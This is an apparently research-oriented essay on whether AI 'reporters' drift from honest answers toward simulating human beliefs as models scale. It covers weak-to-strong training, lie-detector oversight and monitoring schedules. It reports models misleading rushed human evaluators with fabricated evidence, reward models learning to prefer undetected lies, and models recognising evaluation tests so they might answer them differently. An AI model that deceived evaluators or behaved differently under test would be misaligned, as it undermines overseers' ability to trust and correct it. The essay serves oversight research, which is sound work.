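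This might be a failure of knowledge rather than honesty. In one setting, the prompt put a star beside a wrong answer, and the model chose that answer but gave a reason that didn't mention the star. It may not have known the real cause of its choice. Christiano's design avoids this problem by testing only knowledge that the model already uses. The labels were also noisy, since a review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them.

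Without training, larger models were much better at recognising lies. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, while small models did little better than chance. That left almost no room for training to improve the largest model, so the experiment can't show whether honesty generalises better with size. The rate of lying didn't rise or fall consistently with size. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lied slightly less than the 80-billion one (20.1% against 23.8%), but OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model lied more than the 20-billion version (41.7% against 25.6%).

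A simpler test is to train a model on easy questions with correct answers and then ask it hard ones. OpenAI researchers tried this with chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Each puzzle had a rating based on how difficult people found it. Models trained on puzzles rated below about 1,000 improved on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did about as well as before, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty. Neither result shows whether the models were simulating people, because nobody compared the models' wrong answers with the ones people typically give.

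### Strong students and weak supervisors

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues used labels that contained mistakes. They first trained a small model on correct answers and used it as a supervisor to label new examples. A larger model, the student, trained on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels instead, to show what the student could have achieved. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

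PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student recovers half the gap. A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out in its account of the method.

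The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
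| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Remains poor |

PGR can fall as students get larger even if they don't copy more mistakes, because the ceiling rises too. In an experiment with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% and a stronger one 64.2%, but the stronger student recovered less of the gap (41.5% against 57.8%) because its ceiling was higher, at 74.9%.

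Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which means the students were repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student that knew every answer would agree with it on only those 70. If a student instead agrees on 63 of the 70 correct answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, its agreement is 81%. Its accuracy is 75%, because it also corrects the other 12 mistakes. This student is more accurate than its supervisor but still repeats 60% of the supervisor's mistakes. A model can therefore generalise beyond its judge and still largely simulate the judge on questions the judge gets wrong.

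On language tasks, larger students consistently repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Overall agreement between students and supervisors also fell with student size in chess and in predicting preferences. If people's mistakes were like a small model's, a reporter would become more truthful as it grew, contrary to the crossover argument.

Part of this decline may occur because larger models know more answers, not because they copy less. A large model would share fewer mistakes with a small one even if it had trained on correct labels. To measure copying alone, researchers would have to subtract the mistakes that the ceiling model shares with the supervisor.

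Copying also increased during training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Such a student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before it had seen every example once. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but developers can't identify the peak without correct labels. Even so, larger students ended up repeating fewer mistakes than small ones.

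Training on flawed labels didn't erase the students' internal information about the correct answers. On some language tasks, a probe trained on correct answers scored 72% on the original large model and 78% after the model had trained on the weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82% from fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student represented some correct answers that it did not give.

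### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic about human supervision. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, but nobody had trained the GPT-4 models to predict small language models. They tested this concern by making the supervisor's mistakes easier to imitate.

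In the first test, the student was a simple classifier that read features from inside a language model. The supervisor was a classifier that used only some of the same features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of mistakes, the student recovered from the random ones but kept the systematic ones.

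In a second test, the researchers chose which correct labels to flip while keeping the error rate fixed. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students began to copy the mistakes much sooner than when the mistakes came from a small model, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how a reporter will behave.

The most extreme test added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer and asking the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students barely improved on their supervisors. This setup resembles sycophancy, because the prompt contains the supervisor's view. It is also the limiting case of a human simulator, because predicting the supervisor takes almost no computation. Most of the benefit of a stronger student disappeared as imitation went from hard in the original experiment to trivial in this one, but the researchers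 didn't test enough intermediate cases to show how abruptly that happens.

A change to the training objective helped in many of the original tasks. The new loss was

L = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor) + α × CE(student, student's own confident answer)

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for disagreement, and α is at most 0.75. The second term rewards the student for trusting its own answer when it differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the prompt included the supervisor's answer, the average PGR was only about 0.05 even with this loss. The method relies on the student's first instinct being the truth, so it could entrench the wrong answer in a model that instinctively gives the human view.

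Several later papers try to explain which mistakes a student inherits. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the harmful ones involve distinctions that the strong model represents clearly and the weak model doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy and a supervisor with 70% could produce a model with 75% because the two know different things. It studies 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The supervisors have 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students have 7 to 9 billion, a much narrower size range than in the GPT-4 experiments.

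Theorists also disagree about what more training does. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends limiting how long the student trains, to keep it from fitting its supervisor's mistakes. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simple type of model whose behaviour they could calculate. They found that under some conditions, the student's error falls with more data at the best possible rate even if the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. Both papers treat the supervisor as a weaker learner, not as a person whose mistakes the student has already learned to predict.

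### A judge who misses some lies

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a systematic blind spot. They used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion.

In each training example, an AI assistant has information that it might hide. In one, the assistant knows that a technology company has obtained an activist's personal data, and the activist asks how the protest against that company is going. Each example includes an honest reply and a deceptive one, and a probe checks both for signs of lying. Replies that the probe flags go to an expert who penalises lies, and the rest go to a cheaper judge who prefers lies to the truth. In the resulting labels, a lie that the probe missed ranks above the honest reply about 73% of the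 time, compared with 12% for a lie that the probe caught.

A reward model then learns to predict these preferences. When the probe caught at most 80% of lies, larger reward models were better at learning to prefer the lies it missed. When it caught more, there was no significant trend with model size. This is direct evidence that larger models can be better at learning a judge's mistakes, provided the training data contain enough of them.

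After training, the larger language models were nevertheless less deceptive. With a probe that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of replies that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues say this is partly because the larger models already told fewer undetected lies before reinforcement learning, which offset their reward models' stronger preference for such lies.

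The improvement is weak evidence about what happens when the labels are often wrong. The weaker judge's preference for lies affects only about one training pair in 100 if the probe catches 99% of lies, but 40 in 100 if it catches 60%. The decline in undetected lies with model size was robust only when the probe caught at least 80%. Some of that decline could also come from better probes, because lies that the final check detects aren't counted. All the facts that an assistant might hide were in its prompt, so the models didn't have to report anything that only they had worked out.

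The statistical test shows that undetected deception tended to fall as the Llama models grew, but not whether it fell steadily. The five models span a factor of 405 in size, so neighboring sizes differ by a factor of about 4.5 on average, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest.

### People with little time to check

The judges in those experiments were computer programs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how human evaluators responded to models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

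One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The other task was to write computer programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check. The researchers knew which answers were right from people who had worked on the questions without a time limit, and which programs were right from an average of 34 tests per program.

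For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one based on earlier human judgments of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
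|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others.

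These models changed what people thought by giving them misleading arguments, which goes beyond simulating human beliefs. Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from the models' training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other two experiments have not been tested with corrections. Even if the original results hold, they can't show whether the gap between approval and correctness grows with model size, because each task used a single 7-billion-parameter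 model.

### Telling the model how good the judge is

Developers could describe the judge to the model instead of removing the judge's mistakes. Harris and colleagues took a similar approach in their evaluation-conditioned training, where they described the labels to the model.

The experiment with false sums is less demanding than it sounds. In training, a model always earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the judge was. The truthful answer therefore earned more whenever the judge's suggestibility was below 1. The models that followed the labels had to generalize to a stricter judge, but they had already seen many cases in which the truthful answer earned more.

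Their other experiment was harder because none of the training articles came from an unbiased writer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to write about politics from four points of view, each with a matching label. The researchers then gave it a new label, "UNBIASED". Its replies were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop caused by training without them.

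A reporter could similarly learn from answers marked with how long the judge had to think, and then answer for a judge who can't be fooled. But it might give the answer people imagine such a judge would give, which is another form of human simulation. Each experiment used only one model size (7 billion parameters for the sums and 8 billion for the articles), so nobody knows whether larger models would interpret these labels more truthfully.

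### Whether copying rises, falls or jumps with size

| Experiment | Judge | Range of sizes | Trend as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Smaller language model | Factor of about 10 million in pretraining computation | Students repeat fewer of the judge's mistakes |
| Lie-detector training, reward models | Simulated judge who misses some lies | 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (Llama) | Models learn the blind spot better if it affects enough examples |
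| Lie-detector training, finished models | The same judge | The same sizes | Fewer undetected lies, most clearly when the probe catches most lies |
| Training on human approval | People with little time | 7 billion parameters | Not tested |
| Training with a description of the judge | Simulated biased or suggestible judge | 7 billion and 8 billion parameters | Not tested |

The falling trend in the first row and the rising trend in the second are compatible because the judges make different kinds of mistakes. A small language model's mistakes are irregular, and a large model has had little training in predicting them. The simulated judge in the lie-detector experiments follows a simple rule, which a large reward model can learn from fewer examples. People's mistakes are probably easier for a language model to predict than a small model's, so the weak-to-strong trend is poor evidence that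 larger reporters would copy people less.

Neither of the two studies that tested a wide range of model sizes describes a sudden jump. But both report averages, such as the median over 22 language tasks, which could hide abrupt switches on individual tasks. The chess and preference results also show that the effect of size depends on the task, even within one family of models.

Christiano was sceptical of people who accept that current models fail to generalise honesty but expect future models to succeed simply because they are smarter. The results so far give some support to both sides. In many language tasks, larger models more often improve on the weak labels they are trained on. But the improvement nearly vanishes when the judge's answer is easy to predict, and larger models tend to be better at predicting people.

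### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would train reporters of many closely spaced sizes on labels that contain human mistakes. The passage questions that Wen and colleagues used would be a good starting point, because evaluators with three minutes often disagreed with readers who had no time limit. But the evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time on a two-way choice, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so many of their mistakes were probably random. To find shared mistakes, researchers would need several evaluators for each question and would keep the questions on which most of them chose the same wrong answer. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children label the data, which would be another source of human mistakes.

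Chess would make a good second subject. Chess engines can supply the right answer in almost any position, and records of amateur games show which mistakes people tend to make. A model trained to predict strong players' moves would have learned things about a position that beginners can't see. Researchers could train its reporter on positions that beginners judge correctly, then test it on traps that most beginners fall for.

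The reporters would need at least three sets of training labels:

- **Correct labels on easy questions.** These include only questions that the human judges get right, as in the SmartVault.
- **Labels with human mistakes.** These also include some questions on which most judges make the same mistake.
- **Labels with random mistakes.** These have the same error rate, but nobody could predict which labels are wrong.

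If reporters copied human mistakes much more than random ones, the cause would be the predictability of the mistakes and not the error rate.

Each model would also need two controls, both trained on separate hard questions. One control learns the correct answers and the other learns the human judges' answers. Researchers would then give all the reporters new questions that people get wrong, and calculate

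S = (j − j_T) / (j_H − j_T)

where j is how often the reporter gives the human answer, j_T is the same rate for the control trained on the truth, and j_H is the rate for the control trained on human answers. Suppose the truthful control gives the human answer 10% of the time and the human-trained control 90%. A reporter that gives it 30% of the time scores 0.25, so it is a quarter of the way from the first control to the second.

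A small model that doesn't know the truth will give many human answers by accident. Its truthful control will too, so comparing the model with that control helps researchers avoid mistaking ignorance for simulation of human beliefs. If the truthful and human-simulating controls barely differ, the model can't do one or both of the tasks, and researchers should leave it out instead of treating its score as a halfway point between truthful reporting and simulation.

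Doubling the parameter count repeatedly from 0.5 billion to 128 billion gives nine model sizes. If the transition spans a factor of four in size, about two of those models would fall inside it. If it spans a factor of 1.3, the chance that any would is 38%. Researchers could train extra sizes wherever two neighbouring sizes gave very different results. All the predictors would need the same training data and recipe, which rules out most existing model families.

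Each size also needs repeated runs. Suppose reporters at some size are equally likely to become truthful or to become simulators. With three runs, there is a 25% chance that all three turn out the same way and researchers miss the split. With ten runs, the chance is about 0.2%. Ten runs for each of nine sizes and three sets of labels would require 270 reporters, plus the controls. Fine-tuning that many reporters takes far less compute than training 270 predictors, but it would capture only chance differences between reporters that share a predictor.

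A smaller experiment, using a single model size, could fill the gap between the original weak-to-strong results and the case where the prompt contains the judge's answer. Researchers could include a hint that matches the judge's answer 60% of the time, then 70%, and so on up to 100%. If copying rose steadily as the hint matched more often, a model that gradually got better at predicting people might also shift gradually. If copying stayed low until the hint matched almost every time and then rose sharply, a small improvement in predicting people could be enough to turn a truthful reporter into a simulator.

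## Whether tracking across models would catch the shift in time

A developer could train a reporter for every new predictor, test it on questions that people get wrong, and still get no warning of the shift. The score might stay flat until the shift was nearly over, or one model might be so much larger than the last that the whole shift happened between them. There might also be too few questions to tell a small rise in the score from chance.

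### Jumps that come from the scoring

GPT-3 seemed to learn three-digit addition suddenly at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA seemed to do so at 68 billion. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses this example to explain a dispute about whether such jumps are real. The researchers who reported the jumps had counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps.

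If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability p^L. The table shows six imaginary models that give ten-digit answers.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

The share of correct digits rises by about ten points from each model to the next, while the share of correct answers barely moves at first and then rises from 11% to 90% in two steps. A short test would make that rise look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero, and the second would too more than half the time.

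Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks by how far they were from the right ones, and the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tasks, more than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had reported appeared under two scores, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues could also produce jumps in image-processing networks by picking a harsh enough score. Schaeffer said of human-level AI in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

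Other researchers were less convinced. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of sudden abilities, argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is a good reason to care about jumps in whole answers, but developers who want warning can also track the smoother score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper did not explain how to predict which scores would jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticised how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. Under their method, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% across four models would not have counted as a jump, despite the 70-point rise between the last two.

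In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found thresholds that did not depend on harsh scoring. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested copies saved during training on 12 sets of questions. They compared each copy's results with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight sets, performance improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The exam results had the same threshold when Du and colleagues measured the probability a model gave the right option.

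The exam format may partly explain this threshold, because Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on one of the same exams to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. But the word problems, which were not multiple-choice, had a threshold in about the same place. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once.

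Performance in Du and colleagues' experiments climbed gradually after the threshold. Nobody could have predicted the climb from earlier results, but a developer who tested models partway up would have seen it. If a shift to simulating human beliefs behaved the same way, frequent testing might still catch it even though forecasts would fail.

### A continuous measure of drift

A reporter that answers yes or no has no digits to multiply, but it does have a threshold. If it always gives its more probable answer, the probability of the human answer could rise from 5% to 45% without changing anything that a user sees. Developers could instead measure

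d = ln(P_H / P_T)

where P_H is the probability that the reporter gives to the human simulator's answer and P_T is the probability that it gives to the true one. They would use only questions on which the two answers differ. When d is −2.2, the human answer gets about 10% of the probability. It gets half at d = 0 and about 90% at d = 2.2. Developers should keep the value for each type of question, because an average can hide types that have already switched.

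A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), helps explain why forecasts tend to miss this kind of change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, so predicting the score requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes as models grow. They thought it might be possible to find scaling laws for wrong answers. A forecast of d would need such a law for the wrong answer that people believe.

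Models that reason before they answer are harder to measure, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that comes first. Developers would have to sample many complete responses to estimate it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very small chances of success and has been used to predict success on individual problems from small models. The same method could measure how often a reporter gives the human answer. If the reporter does so once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

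All this assumes that a reporter can be partway between translating and simulating. The addition networks that Varma and colleagues studied provide some support for that, since a ratio measured inside the network moved steadily while accuracy stayed high. If each training run instead ended with a pure translator or a pure simulator, d would be low in some runs and high in others. Repeated runs would still give some warning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the first successful runs appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so an occasional simulator might appear before most runs produced one.

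### How far apart the models can be

Let w be the width of the transition and g the gap between successive models, both measured in log₁₀ of training computation. A width of 0.1 is a factor of about 1.26 in computation, and a width of 0.5 is a factor of about 3.2. If the shift is equally likely to occur anywhere on this scale, the chance that at least one model falls inside the transition is w/g, or 100% if w is larger than g.

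Catching a model during the transition may not give enough warning, since its reporter could already be giving the human answer 85% of the time. The last three columns of the table therefore show the chance of catching a model before the halfway point, assuming that d rises linearly with log₁₀ computation.

| Width | Gap | A model lands inside | Caught before halfway if the test can detect 10% | If it can detect 2% | If it can detect d = −10 |
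|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Tenfold | 10% | 5% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.1 | Doubling | 33% | 17% | 29% | 76% |
| 0.5 | Tenfold | 50% | 25% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Doubling | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

A more sensitive test can partly make up for wide spacing between models. At d = −10, a reporter gives the human answer about once in 22,000 attempts, so a developer who could measure a rate that low would often see it rise long before it affected users. But this depends heavily on d rising in a straight line. If d stayed flat until a threshold, as exam performance did in Du and colleagues' study, the estimates in the last column would be far too optimistic.

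Spacing the models more closely takes much more computation. If each model uses a tenth of the computation of the next, all the smaller models together use about 11% as much as the largest. With doublings they use 100% as much, and with steps of 0.1 in log₁₀ computation they use nearly 390%. A developer could afford steps that small only well below the frontier. A series with those steps that stopped at 1% of the largest model's computation would use about 5% as much as that model in total, but it would not show a shift that occurred only in larger models.

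Saved copies from a single training run may be a cheaper way to fill the gaps. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens, or around 70 over a run of 3 trillion. Copies with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever the size of the model. If reporters followed the same rule, a developer could train one on each saved copy of a large predictor and pause the run if d began to rise. No study has tested this with reporters. The rule also failed for early copies of the largest LLaMA model, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss. A half-trained large predictor may not organise its knowledge in the same way as a finished small one.

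### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a reporter gives the human answer to 2% of the test questions and its successor does so on 4%. To detect this rise, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

questions per model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

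| Rise in human answers | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |

The formula treats the two sets of questions as independent. If both reporters answer the same questions, and the later one never gives the true answer where the earlier one gave the human answer, about 400 questions are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Near-duplicate questions increase the number needed. If the questions come in groups of ten variations on one scenario, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises from the original 1,140 to about 4,200.

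The continuous measure can need fewer questions. If d has a standard deviation of 3 across questions, a developer can detect an average rise of 0.9 with about 175 questions per model.

Each question needs a known right answer and a wrong answer that most people would give, and few questions have both. If one candidate in 20 qualifies, a set of 1,140 questions requires nearly 23,000 candidates, and having five people answer each candidate means collecting about 114,000 answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4% about two-thirds of the time, but they have been public since 2021.

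A newer statistical method could reduce the number of questions needed, although it may not suit this problem. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes how Sang Truong, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues borrowed a technique from school testing, in which a model that answers correctly gets harder questions next. They could forecast performance with as few as 50 questions, where older methods might need 10,000 or more. To use this technique to test for drift, researchers would have to know which questions a reporter is likely to get wrong first as it starts to simulate people, and nobody has results from a reporter that has shifted. If a reporter gave human answers to 2% of ordinary questions, a test of 50 such questions would have a 36% chance of finding none.

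Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a false rise, because half of the false differences are rises. Over ten new models, the chance of at least one false rise is about 22%. If a developer repeats every positive test on a fresh set of questions, the chance of a false rise drops to about one in 1,600 per comparison, but the developer needs twice as many questions, which are scarce.

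### Forecasting the next model

Developers might not need a model inside the transition if they could extrapolate from the models before it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this works for ordinary skills. They found that only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to describe. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, had no clear trend or stayed flat before rising sharply.

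Small changes to an experiment could also change its trend. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend disappeared because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The ranking of two training datasets could reverse when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They drew on only two earlier projects and thought better methods might make such forecasts more reliable.

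The tasks behind the 39% figure measured skills, so the figure is not the chance that developers could forecast d. It does mean that developers would have to show that a trend held in their own models before relying on it. A crossover would be especially hard to predict by extrapolation, since the curve that fits translators might not fit simulators.

A more promising approach is to look for an earlier change inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how small language models learn to continue repeated sequences. Before they can do so, they develop a component that attends to the previous token. Among 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, those that developed the component earlier almost always acquired the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The typical warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. When the forecasting rule, fixed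 in advance, was applied to two new set-ups, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20 runs.

The same study found that the warning can be false. In an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself, the component also appeared in ten runs in which the models could not acquire the ability. A rule based on the component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule based on more of the known mechanism gave none.

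Tracking reporters poses a similar problem. The obvious precursor of a human simulator is skill at predicting what people believe, but that skill helps a model predict text whether or not its reporter uses it. Treating it as a warning sign would therefore cause false alarms about truthful reporters. A more specific warning sign would require knowing how a simulator works inside a large model, which no one has described yet.

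### Larger steps and broken series

Recent progress may have widened the steps between models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that the models had not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens.

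In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a developer releases a model every three months, the typical drop in loss between models has grown from about 0.0055 to 0.039. A transition spanning a 0.02 drop in loss would once have contained three or four models, but at the new rate there is only about a 51% chance that it contains any.

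Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. He mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The explanation matters for predicting the size of future steps. But if the shift to simulating human beliefs had happened within this step, a one-off catch-up would have been just as bad for tracking as a lasting acceleration.

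OpenAI's models changed a great deal during the years when their pretraining loss stayed flat. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can also change how a model treats users, so a reporter could shift without any change in pretraining loss.

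Training computation is also an unstable axis for comparing models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with data and designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a 2019 recipe would need about 44 times as much computation to match a 2025 one, a larger difference than a tenfold step in size. Patel and Han caution that better data may help large models less.

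Several parts of a recipe often change together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes how developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. A change in d over that period would have had at least three possible causes. Developers could separate the effect of the recipe from that of scale by training one of their old model sizes with each new recipe, because any rise in d at the old size would be due to the recipe.

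METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at telling tests of how they behave from tests of what they can do. So a reporter might recognise a drift test and answer it differently from ordinary questions.

### A tracking programme

A useful programme would set its questions, the spacing between models and its rules for halting before the first test, because a developer who has just paid for a large model has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result.

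| What to measure | What would trigger a halt |
|---|---|
| Drift (d) on questions that people get wrong | The trend predicts that the next model will pass −2.2, or the share of human answers rises by two points and does so again on fresh questions |
| The number of planted human mistakes that a reporter tolerates before it starts to simulate people | The number approaches a realistic estimate of the mistakes in the actual labels |
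| Separate reporters trained on true answers and on human answers to hard questions | The two give the same answers, so the drift test has stopped working |
| The gap between a probe's answers and the reporter's | The gap widens on questions that people get wrong, and the original predictor does not show the same change |

The second measure might give the earliest warning, because in the worked example of the crossover, tolerance for mistakes fell steadily while the reporter's answers were still truthful. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a related method for studying skills. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to change the scale at which the ability appears, then used the results to fit a law predicting when it would emerge. Planting mistakes would likewise let researchers study the shift in small models, which take less compute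 to run repeatedly.

Doubling the computation from one model to the next is a reasonable starting point. A developer would add models in between, or test saved copies, wherever two neighbouring results differed by more than chance. Small sizes would get about ten runs each. The largest predictor would probably get only one, but several reporters could share it. The developer would have to run every test both before and after reinforcement learning.

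Suppose three models, each with twice the computation of the last, have average d values of −7.0, −6.1 and −5.2, a rise of 0.9 per doubling. Another doubling should bring d to −4.3. A tenfold increase, about 3.3 doublings, would bring it to roughly −2.2, where the human answer gets a tenth of the probability. Under the rule in the table, the developer could train a model twice as large but not one ten times as large. The smaller step would also provide another measurement of d, which might show that d was no longer rising in a straight line.

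During a halt, the developer would neither train larger predictors nor rely on the reporter for answers that people can't check. The halt would last until someone had found the cause. AI companies are already discussing a similar proposal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A drift test could serve as one of those milestones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One of them, Lorica reports, is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

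### Whether partial warning is enough

Even with doublings, a developer would miss a transition of width 0.1 about two times in three. This may be tolerable, partly because a completed shift is easy to detect. If the share of human answers rises from 2% to 90% between one model and the next, 20 questions are more than enough to show it. The developer would get no warning, but could still discover the shift before anyone used the new reporter and keep the old system running in the meantime.

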